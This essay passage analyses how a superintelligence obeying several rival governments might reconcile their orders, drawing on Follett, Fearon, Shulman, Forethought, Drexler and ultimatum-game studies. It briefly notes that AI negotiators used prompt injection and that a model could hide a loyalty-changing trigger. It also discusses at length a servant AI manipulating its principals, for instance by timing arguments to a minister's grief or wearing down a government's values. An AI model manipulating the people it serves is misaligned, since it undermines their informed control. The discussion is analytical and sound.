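So far the servant has known every principal's true ranking, but human bargainers often conceal theirs. Follett describes a wage dispute in Massachusetts in which the lowest-paid women earned about $8 or $9 a week and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could expect such a large increase at once, so the employers still did not know what the women thought they should have. Follett blamed compromise, because people who expect to end up in the middle have a reason to ask for too much.

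Her remedy was for both sides to "put your cards on the table" and to look for the real demand behind the stated one. Principals of a shared superintelligence might have good reason to hide what they want. If Belmere knows that the servant will look for a trade, it can pretend to care a lot about the water and then ask for something extra for giving it up. If Arvane does the same with the tolls, the two governments seem to value everything equally, and the servant can't find the profitable trade. This is close to Fearon's point that leaders have a motive to misrepresent what they know about themselves.

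A superintelligence might see through the pretence by studying each government's budgets, past decisions and internal debates. But it obeys Belmere as well as Arvane, and Belmere could order it not to use anything it learned that way. It would then have to disobey or search for options using false information. The principals could avoid this by agreeing beforehand that it may rely on its own judgement of what each of them wants. Each government would then have to accept that the superintelligence might act on what it really wants instead of what it claims to want, and a government that bargains well might prefer no agreement.

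Follett thought we could often integrate where we now compromise, and she warned people never to let themselves be "bullied by an 'either-or'". But she did not claim that every conflict has a solution like the library window, and she said she was not denying that there is tragedy in life. Some disputes rest on a mistake about the facts and might end once someone corrected it, without any new option. To settle the others, there must be an option that the principals will accept.

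### What AI mediators and negotiators have done

Existing AI systems already search for agreement in a limited way. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 participants. People in small groups each wrote their opinion on a social or political question. The system drafted statements the group might agree on, predicted how each member would rank them, and selected one with high predicted rankings across the group. The members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

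Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. Like the model above, the procedure generates candidates and looks for one that everybody ranks highly. The successful statements also took account of minority objections instead of just repeating the majority's view.

The lead over human mediators is real but modest, and the mediators were not professionals. More importantly, people give up very little by agreeing on a statement. Endorsing a sentence about balancing the interests of landlords and tenants doesn't require a landlord to lower the rent or a tenant to give up a home. People can also agree on a statement because it is general, just as very broad purposes seem to reconcile contradictory orders. The experiments show that an AI system can find words that people with different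 opinions will accept, which is useful at the start of a negotiation, but not that the same people would accept a loss.

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held an international competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The negotiators then bargained with one another more than 180,000 times in several scenarios. Warm negotiators did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming value for themselves. Some entrants used tactics peculiar to AI, such as prompt injection, in which one negotiator sends the other a message that works as a hidden instruction.

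The competition is some evidence that AI negotiators can reach deals on a large scale, and that a cooperative manner helps them as it helps people. But each AI tried to do well for one side, whereas a shared superintelligence would have to serve both at once, so it would have no opponent to charm or deceive. The results are better evidence of what might happen if Arvane and Belmere each had their own system. Also, the people who wrote the AIs' instructions were trying to win a contest and did not have to live under the agreements.

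Yang and colleagues' scheduling test is closer to a shared servant's situation. Even the best model failed about a fifth of the time, so current systems still miss solutions in a search much simpler than the one the three states would need. Meeting times are also easy to agree on, since people usually care little about the time as long as they can attend.

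## Would better information bring the principals' orders together?

Two principals can give opposite orders simply because one of them is wrong about the facts. Suppose two governments, Arvane and Belmere, both want to prevent floods in the towns below an old dam. Arvane believes that a higher dam would hold back more water, so it orders the superintelligence to raise the dam by ten metres. Belmere believes that the extra load would crack the foundations, so it orders the superintelligence to leave the dam alone. The orders contradict each other, so the superintelligence cannot carry out both, however many options it considers. But if it surveys the rock and can show Belmere that the foundations are sound, Belmere will probably withdraw its order.

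Mistakes about strength can do even more harm. In Fearon's example, two states bargain over $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. Suppose each wrongly believes it has an 80% chance of winning. Each then values war at 0.8 × $100 − $20 = $60, and no division of $100 gives both states that much. If an adviser convinces both that the chance is really 50%, an even split is again better for both than fighting. The two states can then make peace, even though the adviser has created no wealth and found no new option.

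### What a trusted adviser could settle

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that trustworthy AI advisers could remove much of this kind of disagreement. His main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which he thinks did more than $10 trillion of damage. Local officials in Wuhan may have held back bad news to protect their careers. If they and their superiors had trusted an AI adviser, they could have reported the outbreak and pointed to its advice if anyone blamed them. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped others from testing for the virus while its own test was faulty, and Shulman thinks a trusted adviser would have told the country's leaders to overrule it. He also thinks governments would have spent far more on early vaccines if politicians could have defended the spending with a credible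 forecast.

Nearly everyone in these cases wanted the pandemic to end, so the cases are favourable to Shulman's argument. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether the opposition party might have consulted its own advisers about how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman replied that many people would find this appalling. He added that such tactics work mainly when voters blame the wrong party, and that honest AI would make voters less likely to do so. But his answer assumes that both parties need the same voters. Arvane and Belmere don't share an electorate, and a better-informed Belmere might discover new ways to gain that leave Arvane worse off.

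Principals would also have to believe the adviser, and they have good reason to doubt an AI that a rival built. Shulman proposes that each side train its own model to predict events accurately, then examine the model's inner workings to find out what it represents as true. He expects honest AIs built this way to give the same answers whoever builds them, just as scientists of every religion agree that dinosaurs existed many millions of years ago. Someone who understood none of the methods could still see that the rivals' AIs agreed.

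Shulman admits that such trust is hardest to establish early on, while one country or company is well ahead in AI. The leader may refuse to hand over its model, which gives it much of its bargaining power, and the other side cannot reliably check the model for a hidden trigger that would change its loyalties. A jointly commanded superintelligence raises a further problem, because it obeys both sides. If Belmere ordered it to exaggerate the cracks in the dam and Arvane ordered it to report the truth, it would again have contradictory orders. The states would need to agree in advance that it may not deceive any of them.

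Some facts may remain unknown. Shulman points out that a program can learn Go from millions of games, but the world economy has only one history to learn from. He expects AI to forecast recessions much better than economists do, though not nearly as well as it could with data from billions of planets. An honest adviser answers such questions with a probability. If it puts the higher dam's chance of failing at 5%, Arvane may think the risk worth taking and Belmere may not, even though both accept the figure.

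People may also prefer advisers that confirm what they already believe. Shulman thinks very few people want a service that openly promises to lie, but they might well accept one that promised to protect their faith or politics from corrupting influences. A ruling party could use AI to raise its officials' scores on a loyalty index, until later leaders really believed the propaganda. Shulman's best guess is still that AI will bring "largely convergence on empirical truth wherever it exists". He supports this mostly with historical analogies, such as the spread of the scientific method, and has no direct evidence from societies with such advisers.

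### Would the principals' values converge too?

Correcting the facts can change what people value. Shulman observes that defenders of old moral rules usually relied on factual claims as well. For example, some people who wanted to keep women out of a profession argued that women did not want to enter it, although a ban would have been pointless if that were true. When such claims are shown to be false, the rule loses some of its support.

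A more ambitious hope is that people would want the same things if they knew enough and thought for long enough. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision was for box A but his "volition" was for box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. The coherent extrapolated volition of humankind is what we would wish for if we knew more, thought more quickly, had matured together and had become the people we would like to be. An AI built on this plan would act where those wishes agreed.

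Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain such a wish to the person who supposedly has it. Fred would agree about box B at once. But suppose Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve, and says he wants to stop Steve hurting people when he just hates him. A Fred who had outgrown his hatred would be horrified by the plan, but today's Fred might need a lot of persuading. Some wishes may be so distant that today's Fred could not even understand them. An obedient superintelligence takes its orders from today's Fred, so a more distant wish matters to it only if he comes to share that wish.

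Yudkowsky also did not assume that everyone's wishes would agree. He thought a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. If the extrapolated wishes were too chaotic, the AI was to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. Coherent extrapolated volition is therefore a plan for acting on any agreement that exists, and it is not evidence that people's wishes would agree.

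If moral disputes persist because the reasoning is too hard for us, a superintelligence might settle them, which is a reason to expect more agreement than we see today. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that Forethought quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom speculates that philosophy has made slow progress on its old problems because human brains are ill suited to them. He compares our most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs", barely able to do philosophy at all.

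Forethought doubts that better information would bring people to the same values, even if nobody made any mistakes. Its comparison of pleasure and satisfied preferences suggested that people may agree about goods such as health only because these help with almost any goal. People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A principal commanding a superintelligence might feel much less pressure to conform.

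Forethought compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot. After 10 metres they are still close together, whichever way they went, but after 100 miles a one-degree difference in direction puts them nearly 3 kilometres apart. On this view, people agree about morality today partly because they have not thought about it for long. With a superintelligence, each person might run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought, and their views could move much further apart.

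The comparison with walkers leaves out two things that might make people's views converge: a moral truth that careful thinkers could discover, and the psychology that humans share. According to Forethought, if there is a moral truth, it would probably strike most people as strange, and they might decline to act on it or even to learn it. If there is none, shared psychology would have to settle a very large number of open choices, which Forethought calls free parameters. Two people might both conclude that the best future contains as much pleasure as possible and still disagree about what pleasure is, which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. They might also reflect in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to their first intuitions.

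Many people would not accept the results of such reflection. Forethought imagines someone buying a birthday present for a partner. After countless years of moral reflection, the buyer might conclude that a partner's interests deserve no more weight than anyone else's, but that would hardly be a reason to cancel the present. Reflection on what is good for everyone is also irrelevant to a principal that only wants what is good for itself. The governments of Arvane and Belmere might each still want more of the river even if their advisers agreed completely about ethics.

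Forethought's standard is demanding, though. People would have to agree closely enough to bring about one of the best possible futures, and Forethought thinks small differences in values could lose most of what such a future offers. Arvane, Belmere and Corland only need to agree on a limited list of orders, and they may still be able to trade where their values differ. Forethought's argument gives them little reason to fear that correcting simple mistakes will make them disagree more. But it counts against the hope that enough thinking would make all their orders compatible.

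### Could another principal's ideal be worthless to you?

Divergence would matter much more if even small differences in values led to very bad outcomes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines that possibility in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), starting from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that if a powerful AI optimised the future for slightly wrong values, the result would contain almost nothing worthwhile. An AI whose values left out our dislike of boredom, for example, might replay one perfect experience forever. Writers on AI safety call an AI with such worthless aims a paperclipper, after an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

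Carlsmith asks why small differences in values would ruin the future only when an AI holds them. Human values differ too, and some of his friends accept views on which endlessly repeated bliss would be a fine future. If small differences ruin everything, Yudkowsky should regard these friends as he would an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Carlsmith extends the reasoning until a person can trust nobody else with great power, not even a later self whose values have shifted slightly after reading a book. On this reasoning, joint principals would each regard the others' ideal futures as worthless, and honest advice about what those futures contained would only confirm that judgment.

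The argument assumes that values that agree about ordinary outcomes will disagree once an optimiser searches far beyond them. Take the earlier bell-curve model, with a correlation of 0.9 between Arvane's and Belmere's scores. Arvane's favourite among a billion options would lie about six standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) above its average. Belmere's score for that option would typically be about 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 standard deviations above average, which beats all but one option in 30 million. So Belmere would be very happy with Arvane's favourite if the correlation holds at the extremes, but if it vanishes there, that option is probably no better for Belmere than one picked at random. Carlsmith acknowledges that a full argument would have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down.

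He does not endorse the bleak conclusion. He thinks very many people would make far better use of the universe than a paperclipper would, and he traces much of the danger to the idea of a single agent with unlimited power. He points out that people have never had identical values, and that they live together partly because nobody can impose an ideal on everyone else.

Several readers objected that people with different values need not be a threat. Matthew Barnett argued in a comment that the same reasoning would make ordinary population growth bad for us, since every new person has different values and reduces our share of power. He doubts that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. Another reader replied that growth may make us richer for now but still leave our values with a smaller share of a very long future. A third imagined a world in which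 everyone wants plenty of tasty food and doesn't care whether anyone else goes hungry. These people could all support an AI that fed everybody, because each of them needs it to include their wishes but doesn't need to control it.

The food example is the most useful of these replies for joint principals because it shows that people who care nothing for each other can still give compatible orders. It works because a limited amount of food is enough for each person, but states may want some things without limit. Another reader suggested that part of what each of us wants is for other people to get what *they* want. If Arvane cares directly about Belmere's wishes, the two governments' ideals cannot diverge completely, however hard a superintelligence pursues them. Friends and families often care about each other in this way, but rival governments are less likely to.

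### Agreements that depend on a disagreement

Better information can also end an agreement. In Critch and Russell's cake example, half the cake was worth 20 to Alice or Bob, and the whole cake 30. Suppose Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but they could agree in advance that their robot will give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each is 90% sure of getting the cake, so each values the deal at 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for an even split.

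Critch and Russell prove that the robot cannot produce the deal that both Alice and Bob prefer if it weights their interests in a fixed proportion. With equal weights, for example, giving everything to one person scores 0.5 × 30 = 15 and splitting the cake scores 20, so the robot always splits it. Under the theorem, the robot instead multiplies each person's weight by the probability that the person gave to what the robot then sees. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, an even split scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. In general, a policy is Pareto-optimal by the principals' own expectations only if it shifts priority in this way towards whoever predicted better.

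If the robot finds out beforehand that the cake is red and tells them both, the deal is worth nothing to Bob, and he refuses it. Even partial information can make the deal unattractive. If Alice and Bob each think their own guess has a probability p of being right, the deal is worth 30p to each, so it beats an even split only when p is above two-thirds. Once they share the same beliefs, the theorem reduces to fixed weights, and they argue again over who should get more.

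States could make similar deals. Arvane and Belmere might agree that part of their border will follow a stream wherever it moves, because each expects the stream to shift in its own favour. If the superintelligence forecasts that the stream will move deep into Belmere's territory, Belmere will no longer want the agreement.

Not every such loss should count against better information. Either Alice or Bob was bound to lose the bet, so the deal could please both only until somebody saw the cake. The deal gives one of them a payoff of 30 and the other 0, while an even split gives each of them 20. Critch and Russell also note that such deals help only if the principals keep to them after learning who was right. An obedient servant makes that harder, because Bob can order it to split the cake after all.

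The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still see no reason to change their own. Principals who trusted a superintelligence's forecasts would usually find such a reason soon. The result therefore matters most when the principals do not trust those forecasts, or when each trusts a different adviser.

### How far AI conversations change beliefs

An honest adviser is of little use if principals ignore it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether an AI could shift notoriously stubborn beliefs. In their experiments, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, then discussed it over three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and stayed lower for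 at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true and none as false.

Later experiments tested persuasion on political questions, where there is often no single correct answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. When these methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

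These experiments make it plausible that a superintelligence could change many minds, but they are weaker evidence that it would bring opponents together. The conspiracy believers moved towards the truth because the researchers had told the AI to argue against a false theory. A persuasive system can also argue for a false theory, and it could divide Arvane and Belmere as easily as it could reconcile them. Governments also differ from individual volunteers, because a minister who changes her mind may still have to convince a cabinet and millions of voters.

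### When persuasion becomes manipulation

If the superintelligence shows Belmere a sound survey of the dam's foundations, it is plainly serving Belmere, and if it invents the survey, it is manipulating Belmere. The case is harder to judge if it says only true things but chooses which ones to say. 80,000 Hours' interview with Shulman covers the same problem in journalism, where a series of accurate reports about one group's misconduct can lead readers to believe falsely that the group behaves worse than others. He suggests testing whether an article makes people's answers more or less accurate on related questions where the truth is already known. Belmere could test the superintelligence's advice the same way. If the advice made its engineers' estimates of how often raised dams fail less accurate, something would be wrong with it even if every sentence in it was true.

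Another useful test is whether the method would have worked just as well if the claim had been false. Suppose the servant learns that Belmere's prime minister lost a brother in a flood, and it brings up the dam on the anniversary of his death. The timing may win her over, but it would have done so even if the dam's foundations were cracked.

Both checks are less useful when the conflict is about values. Perhaps Belmere opposes the dam because the larger lake would cover the village where its national poet was born. Over two years of friendly conversation, the superintelligence might lead the government to care less about the village, and there is no known answer to check that change against. Yudkowsky's rule for human helpers is that if Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions, and that giving Fred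 a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous and then grants it anyway would not be helping him. A fully obedient servant is that kind of genie. It can warn Belmere, but it has to stop arguing if Belmere tells it to.

A servant with several principals could also choose whose mind to change. It could end the dispute by making Belmere care less about the village or Arvane care less about floods, and it might work on whichever government is easier to persuade. Arvane could also order it to persuade Belmere. Without any limit on persuasion, a superintelligence might satisfy all its principals by making them want the same thing. The optimists' claim would then be true, but about as uninteresting as it was when the servant obeyed everyone by closing the toll bridge. Belmere could protect itself by ordering the servant never to raise a subject unless Belmere asks about it. But then Belmere would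 keep any mistakes it did not think to ask about, perhaps including the one about the dam's foundations.

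## Would vastly more resources end competition for them?

Once the superintelligence has built enough power stations, Arvane, Belmere and Corland can each have the 60 gigawatts of electricity they ordered, because each order is for a fixed amount. If Arvane and Belmere had each ordered "as much electricity as possible", they would compete for the output of every new power station.

Drexler addresses this harder case in his 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He accepts that dividing a given stock of resources is zero-sum, however large the stock is. But he thinks rapid growth makes a larger share much less worth fighting for. Suppose two parties each hold half of a total of 1. If the total grows to 1.5 and one party takes 90% of it, the other has only 0.15, less than a third of what it had. If the total grows to 1,000 and one party takes 90%, the other still has 100, which is 200 times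 what it had. Getting a reasonable share of such growth therefore matters far more than getting the biggest share. He adds that a party that tries to take nearly everything provokes a conflict it might lose.

Drexler's 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, puts the typical growth of the world economy at about 3.5% a year. At that rate a 50% expansion takes about 12 years and a thousandfold expansion about 200. His argument depends on AI bringing the thousandfold expansion within the period today's leaders plan for, and on those leaders expecting it. Such an expansion is physically possible, since the energy available on the scale of the solar system is, by the talk's figure, 10²⁶ watts, trillions of times what humanity uses now. Drexler thinks leaders who expected anything on that scale would find it absurd to fight over resources in the South China Sea.

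Nick Bostrom had already argued from diminishing returns in *Superintelligence* (2014), though his argument did not involve growth in resources. He noted that people will not usually bet everything they own on a 50% chance of doubling it, and that a state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. Neither gamble loses anything on average, so someone who valued every unit equally would have no reason to refuse. Most people refuse because what they could win is worth less to them than what they already have. Bostrom warned that an AI with its own goals might lack this caution. If the AI is fully obedient, the outcome depends on whether its principals are cautious.

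### When does a grab pay?

Drexler assumes for illustration that the benefit of resources is logarithmic, so each doubling of wealth is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. With a linear preference, each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last, so the second gain is worth a thousand times the first.

Suppose Arvane and Belmere hold 0.5 each and can share an enlarged total, G, equally. Arvane could instead try to take 90% of it. If the attempt fails, Arvane keeps its present 0.5 and gets none of the growth. Let p be the chance of success, and write ln for the natural logarithm. With logarithmic preferences, Arvane does better on average by trying when

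p × ln(0.9G) + (1 − p) × ln(0.5) > ln(0.5G)

which simplifies to p > ln(G) / ln(1.8G). With linear preferences, the same comparison without the logarithms gives p > (0.5G − 0.5) / (0.9G − 0.5). The table shows how likely success has to be before the grab is worth trying.

| Growth of the total | Logarithmic preferences | Linear preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 41% | 29% |
| 10-fold | 80% | 53% |
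| 1,000-fold | 92% | 56% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 96% | 56% |

The left-hand column supports Drexler. A government with logarithmic preferences and an 80% chance of winning would make the grab if the total were about to grow by half, but would share if it were about to grow a thousandfold. In the thousandfold case it would need to be 92% sure of winning, and few governments can be that sure. In the right-hand column, where preferences are linear, the threshold soon levels off and never rises above five-ninths, or about 56%, because a guaranteed half of the total is worth as much as a five-ninths chance of getting 90% of it. A government with linear preferences and a 60% chance of winning would therefore make the grab however much the total grew. So abundance deters a grab only if the government's preferences have diminishing returns.

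### What a failed grab costs

On a logarithmic scale, raising one's share from 50% to 90% of the total brings a gain of ln(1.8), or about 0.59, however large the total is. The threshold rises with growth only because a failed grab forfeits more. Arvane risks losing a gain of 0.41 on this scale at 1.5-fold growth and 6.9 at thousandfold growth.

Much then depends on the assumption that a failed grab forfeits all the growth. This is reasonable if the growth requires cooperation, for example because a war would wreck the new factories or because the superintelligence could not build them while its principals gave contradictory orders. But perhaps the growth would happen anyway and the two governments are fighting only over who owns it. Suppose the winner gets 90% of the enlarged total and the loser 10%. With logarithmic preferences, a grab is then better than an equal split if its chance of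 success exceeds about 73%. With linear preferences, the threshold is 50%. Both thresholds stay the same whether the total has grown by half or a millionfold.

Timing has a similar effect. Before the expansion, a grab would put an enormous gain at risk for Arvane. Afterwards Arvane already holds 500, and if a failed grab would leave it with that 500, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Drexler's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to sign an agreement now than to keep it later. Fearon's commitment problem applies again unless something makes the agreement hard to break.

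Drexler concedes the point about logarithms in a footnote to the essay. He imagines someone with $100,000 a year to spend. A logarithmic model values a chance of doubling that income the same as a chance of receiving $200 million a year instead of $100 million, but most people would care far more about the first. He infers that how much a difference matters depends on where someone views it from. To someone with an ordinary income, $100 million and $200 million a year both look like unimaginable wealth.

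A satiable preference, one that a limited amount of resources satisfies almost completely, fits this reaction better than a logarithm does. Suppose a government's satisfaction is Q / (Q + 0.5), where Q is the amount of resources it holds. Today it holds 0.5, so it is 50% satisfied. After thousandfold growth, an equal share would leave it 99.90% satisfied and a successful grab 99.94%, a difference hardly worth fighting for. Even the loser of a fight, with a tenth of the enlarged total, would be 99.5% satisfied. With this curve, Drexler's conclusion holds whether or not a failed grab forfeits the growth.

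But Drexler's example is about how people today judge the prospect of $100 million a year, and they may judge differently once they have lived with it for a while. He says his argument depends on leaders facing effectively a single decision about a very large expansion, and that a series of small decisions would be different. Principals who can give a superintelligence new orders every day are closer to the second case, unless they bind themselves at the start.

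### Which wants run out?

There is some evidence that the benefits of wealth flatten out. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) cites research in which life satisfaction rose roughly with the logarithm of income, and in which using more resources added very little to well-being in many wealthy nations. Vallstrom predicts that cooperation will increase as people become richer and safer. He also suggests that advanced civilisations may have left no visible trace because they saw no benefit in colonising whole galaxies.

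The last suggestion is very speculative, and a single civilisation with larger appetites would be enough to undermine it. The research on well-being is more solid, but it concerns what makes people satisfied with their lives, which may differ from what they try to get. A ruler whose happiness stopped rising long ago may still order the superintelligence to acquire more.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that as people become very rich, they spend a larger share of their wealth on whichever desires are slowest to be satisfied. People usually meet their needs for food and comfort first. Once they have plenty of both, even a weak desire with no natural limit can take almost everything that is left. That desire might be to do good on a vast scale, but the paper points out that selfish desires can also be linear, meaning that twice the resources are twice as good. Someone might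 value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more shrines to their own image. A state without such vanity can also have linear preferences if it wants as many citizens as possible, each living well. Twice the resources would support twice as many people, so no amount would be enough.

A weak desire can come to dominate spending as wealth grows. Suppose Arvane's government values its people's comfort logarithmically and also has a slight taste for monuments to the country's founder, valuing each new monument as much as the last. At today's level of wealth, a little extra spending on comfort is worth 1,000 times as much to the government as the same spending on monuments, so it builds none. When Arvane is 1,000 times as rich, extra spending on either is worth the same, and all further wealth goes to monuments. When it is a million times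 as rich, monuments take 99.9% of the budget.

This affects whether the original grab, which forfeits all the growth if it fails, is worth trying. At 1.5-fold growth the government needs a 41% chance of success, as before. At 1,000-fold growth it needs about 90%. But the threshold falls to 67% at 10,000-fold and 56% at a millionfold, the same as for a government that had only ever cared about monuments. Growth first makes Arvane more peaceful and then makes it competitive again, a reversal that would be missed by testing Drexler's argument only at 1,000-fold growth.

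Nobody knows whether real principals have such a desire in reserve. Forethought looks for evidence in billionaires' giving. Billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would bring in about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence against the hope that wealth makes people generous, but it doesn't show whether their other wants would ever run out. Today's billionaires are also a poor guide to decision-makers who, in Forethought's scenario, could be millions or billions of times richer than people are now.

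### Moral views with and without a limit

Principals may also give orders for moral reasons, and moral views differ in how much they require. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* distinguishes bounded views, on which the value of any possible world has a fixed upper limit, from unbounded views, on which it has none. On an unbounded linear view, twice as many flourishing lives are always twice as good. A civilisation from Earth could affect at most about 20 billion galaxies, so on this view an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible.

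Such a person might also take extraordinary risks. Forethought compares a guaranteed utopia limited to our solar system with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in human extinction. If a near-best future means putting 20 billion galaxies to excellent use, the gamble yields 200,000 well-used galaxies on average, so a consistent holder of the linear view would take it. Such a principal would not give up much of the universe for a comfortable life at home.

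Forethought argues that many bounded views behave like linear ones in practice, even though they look easier to satisfy. Whether a view does so depends on what its limit applies to. Suppose Belmere's government thinks that extra flourishing matters less the more of it there is in the whole universe. If the universe is as large as leading theories imply, it probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, and anything Belmere adds is tiny by comparison. Its second galaxy would then be worth almost exactly as much as its first, because neither noticeably changes the total. Belmere would therefore compete for galaxies as a government with linear preferences would.

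If the limit instead applies to the difference that people from Earth make, and it is low enough, a modest share of resources could nearly reach it. But some versions of this view count good and bad things separately, so Belmere might be content with the good it had achieved in its own star system and still be unable to tolerate suffering in Arvane's. Giving Belmere more resources would not resolve that concern, because it is about what Arvane does with its own resources.

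Forethought concludes that only a narrow range of moral views is easy to satisfy. Its standard is a future with more than half the value of the best that humanity could realistically achieve. Most governments have much less in mind when they give an order. A minister who wants hospitals and pensions has an aim that can be satisfied in practice, even if a philosopher could derive unlimited demands from the minister's principles. The argument applies more to principals who think seriously about what the whole universe is for, and a superintelligence might lead more of them to do so.

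### The limits of reachable resources

For principals with linear preferences, the size of the universe sets a limit that no technology removes. A civilisation that already used the whole Milky Way and kept growing by 3.5% a year would need all 20 billion galaxies after about 690 years, even if it could travel between them instantly. Better technology could get more out of each galaxy, but if Arvane and Belmere had divided the galaxies equally, it would improve both halves, and each government would still want the other's half as much as its own. (They might do better by trading if they wanted galaxies for different purposes.)

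This limit doesn't apply to some goods, because one party's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Drexler gives the example of information, which he expects to become more important. If the superintelligence designs a cure for malaria, all three states can use the design. But a state that wants to run as many computers or house as many people as possible needs matter and energy that its neighbour then cannot use.

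Linear preferences do not make war inevitable. The two states in Fearon's example had linear preferences, and both still did better by splitting the $100 evenly than by fighting a war that would cost each of them $20. Even if each had been quite overconfident and put its chance of winning at 65%, it would have valued war at 0.65 × $100 − $20 = $45, which is less than the $50 from an even split.

Growth can remove that safety margin. Suppose the prize rises to $100,000 and a war still costs each state $20. If each state thinks it has a 51% chance of winning, it values war at $50,980, and no division of $100,000 gives both that much. An error of one percentage point is enough to prevent a deal, whereas at the original stakes it took more than twenty. Abundance would then make linear principals more likely to fight. This changes if war becomes more destructive as the prize grows. If each side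 would lose a fifth of the prize, the margin is as wide as before, and if war might destroy everything, it is wider. Drexler's warning that a conflict could end in global destruction concerns the destructive case. The danger is greatest where one side expects to win quickly and with few losses.

### Would the weaker side accept a small share?

Drexler expects parties who foresee great abundance to aim for a division that looks reasonably fair to everyone. Diminishing returns from extra resources do not guarantee such a division, because they weaken the victim's reasons to resist as well as the aggressor's reasons to attack.

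Suppose both governments have logarithmic preferences, and Arvane announces before a thousandfold expansion that it will take 90% of the new total. Belmere can accept the remaining 100, or it can resist and either win an even split of 500 each or stay at its current 0.5. Going from 0.5 to 100 gives Belmere 77% of the benefit of going to 500, so it should resist only if it has more than a 77% chance of winning. At 1.5-fold growth, Arvane's offer would leave Belmere with 0.15, less than it has now, and resisting would be better at any odds. The prospect of great wealth could therefore make it easier for Arvane to bully Belmere without a fight.

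Economists study a similar choice in the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed amounts; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* (Novakova and Flegr, 2013) summarises earlier results in which proposers offered between 40% and 50% of the sum on average, and responders refused offers of 20% or less more than half the time.

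Those experiments mostly involved small sums. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, ran the game in poor villages in northeast India with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest was about $410, a little more than a year's average income in the area. Earlier studies had seen too few low offers to show how people respond to them at high stakes, so the researchers told proposers that the rational choice was to offer as little as possible. Almost all offers were then below 30% of the stake.

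Responders were less likely to refuse a given percentage when more money was at stake. Among 24 pairs playing for about a year's income, only one responder refused, according to a blog summary of the experiment, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015). When the stake was about a month's income, responders refused more than a quarter of the offers. One refusal in 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 20%, but the drop in refusals at higher stakes fits the calculation about Belmere. Proposers also offered a smaller percentage as the stakes rose, which made the divisions less fair. The villagers avoided costly disagreements mostly because responders accepted unequal offers.

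Other studies have found a weaker effect in the same direction. *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (Cameron, 1999), conducted in Indonesia, used stakes of up to three times a participant's monthly spending. Responders became more willing to accept a given percentage as the stakes rose, while proposers hardly changed their offers. *Money talks*, a small laboratory experiment, found that responders refused unfair offers 56% of the time when the stakes were low and 38% when they were high.

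Novakova and Flegr asked 524 Czech biology students how they would play for imaginary sums of between about $1 and $10,000. As the sum rose, the smallest share the students said they would accept fell from an average of 41.9% to 30.1%, or only about three percentage points for each tenfold increase. They still demanded an average of about $3,000 when the sum was $10,000. Imaginary money may explain part of the gap between these students and the Indian villagers, since refusing an offer in a questionnaire costs nothing.

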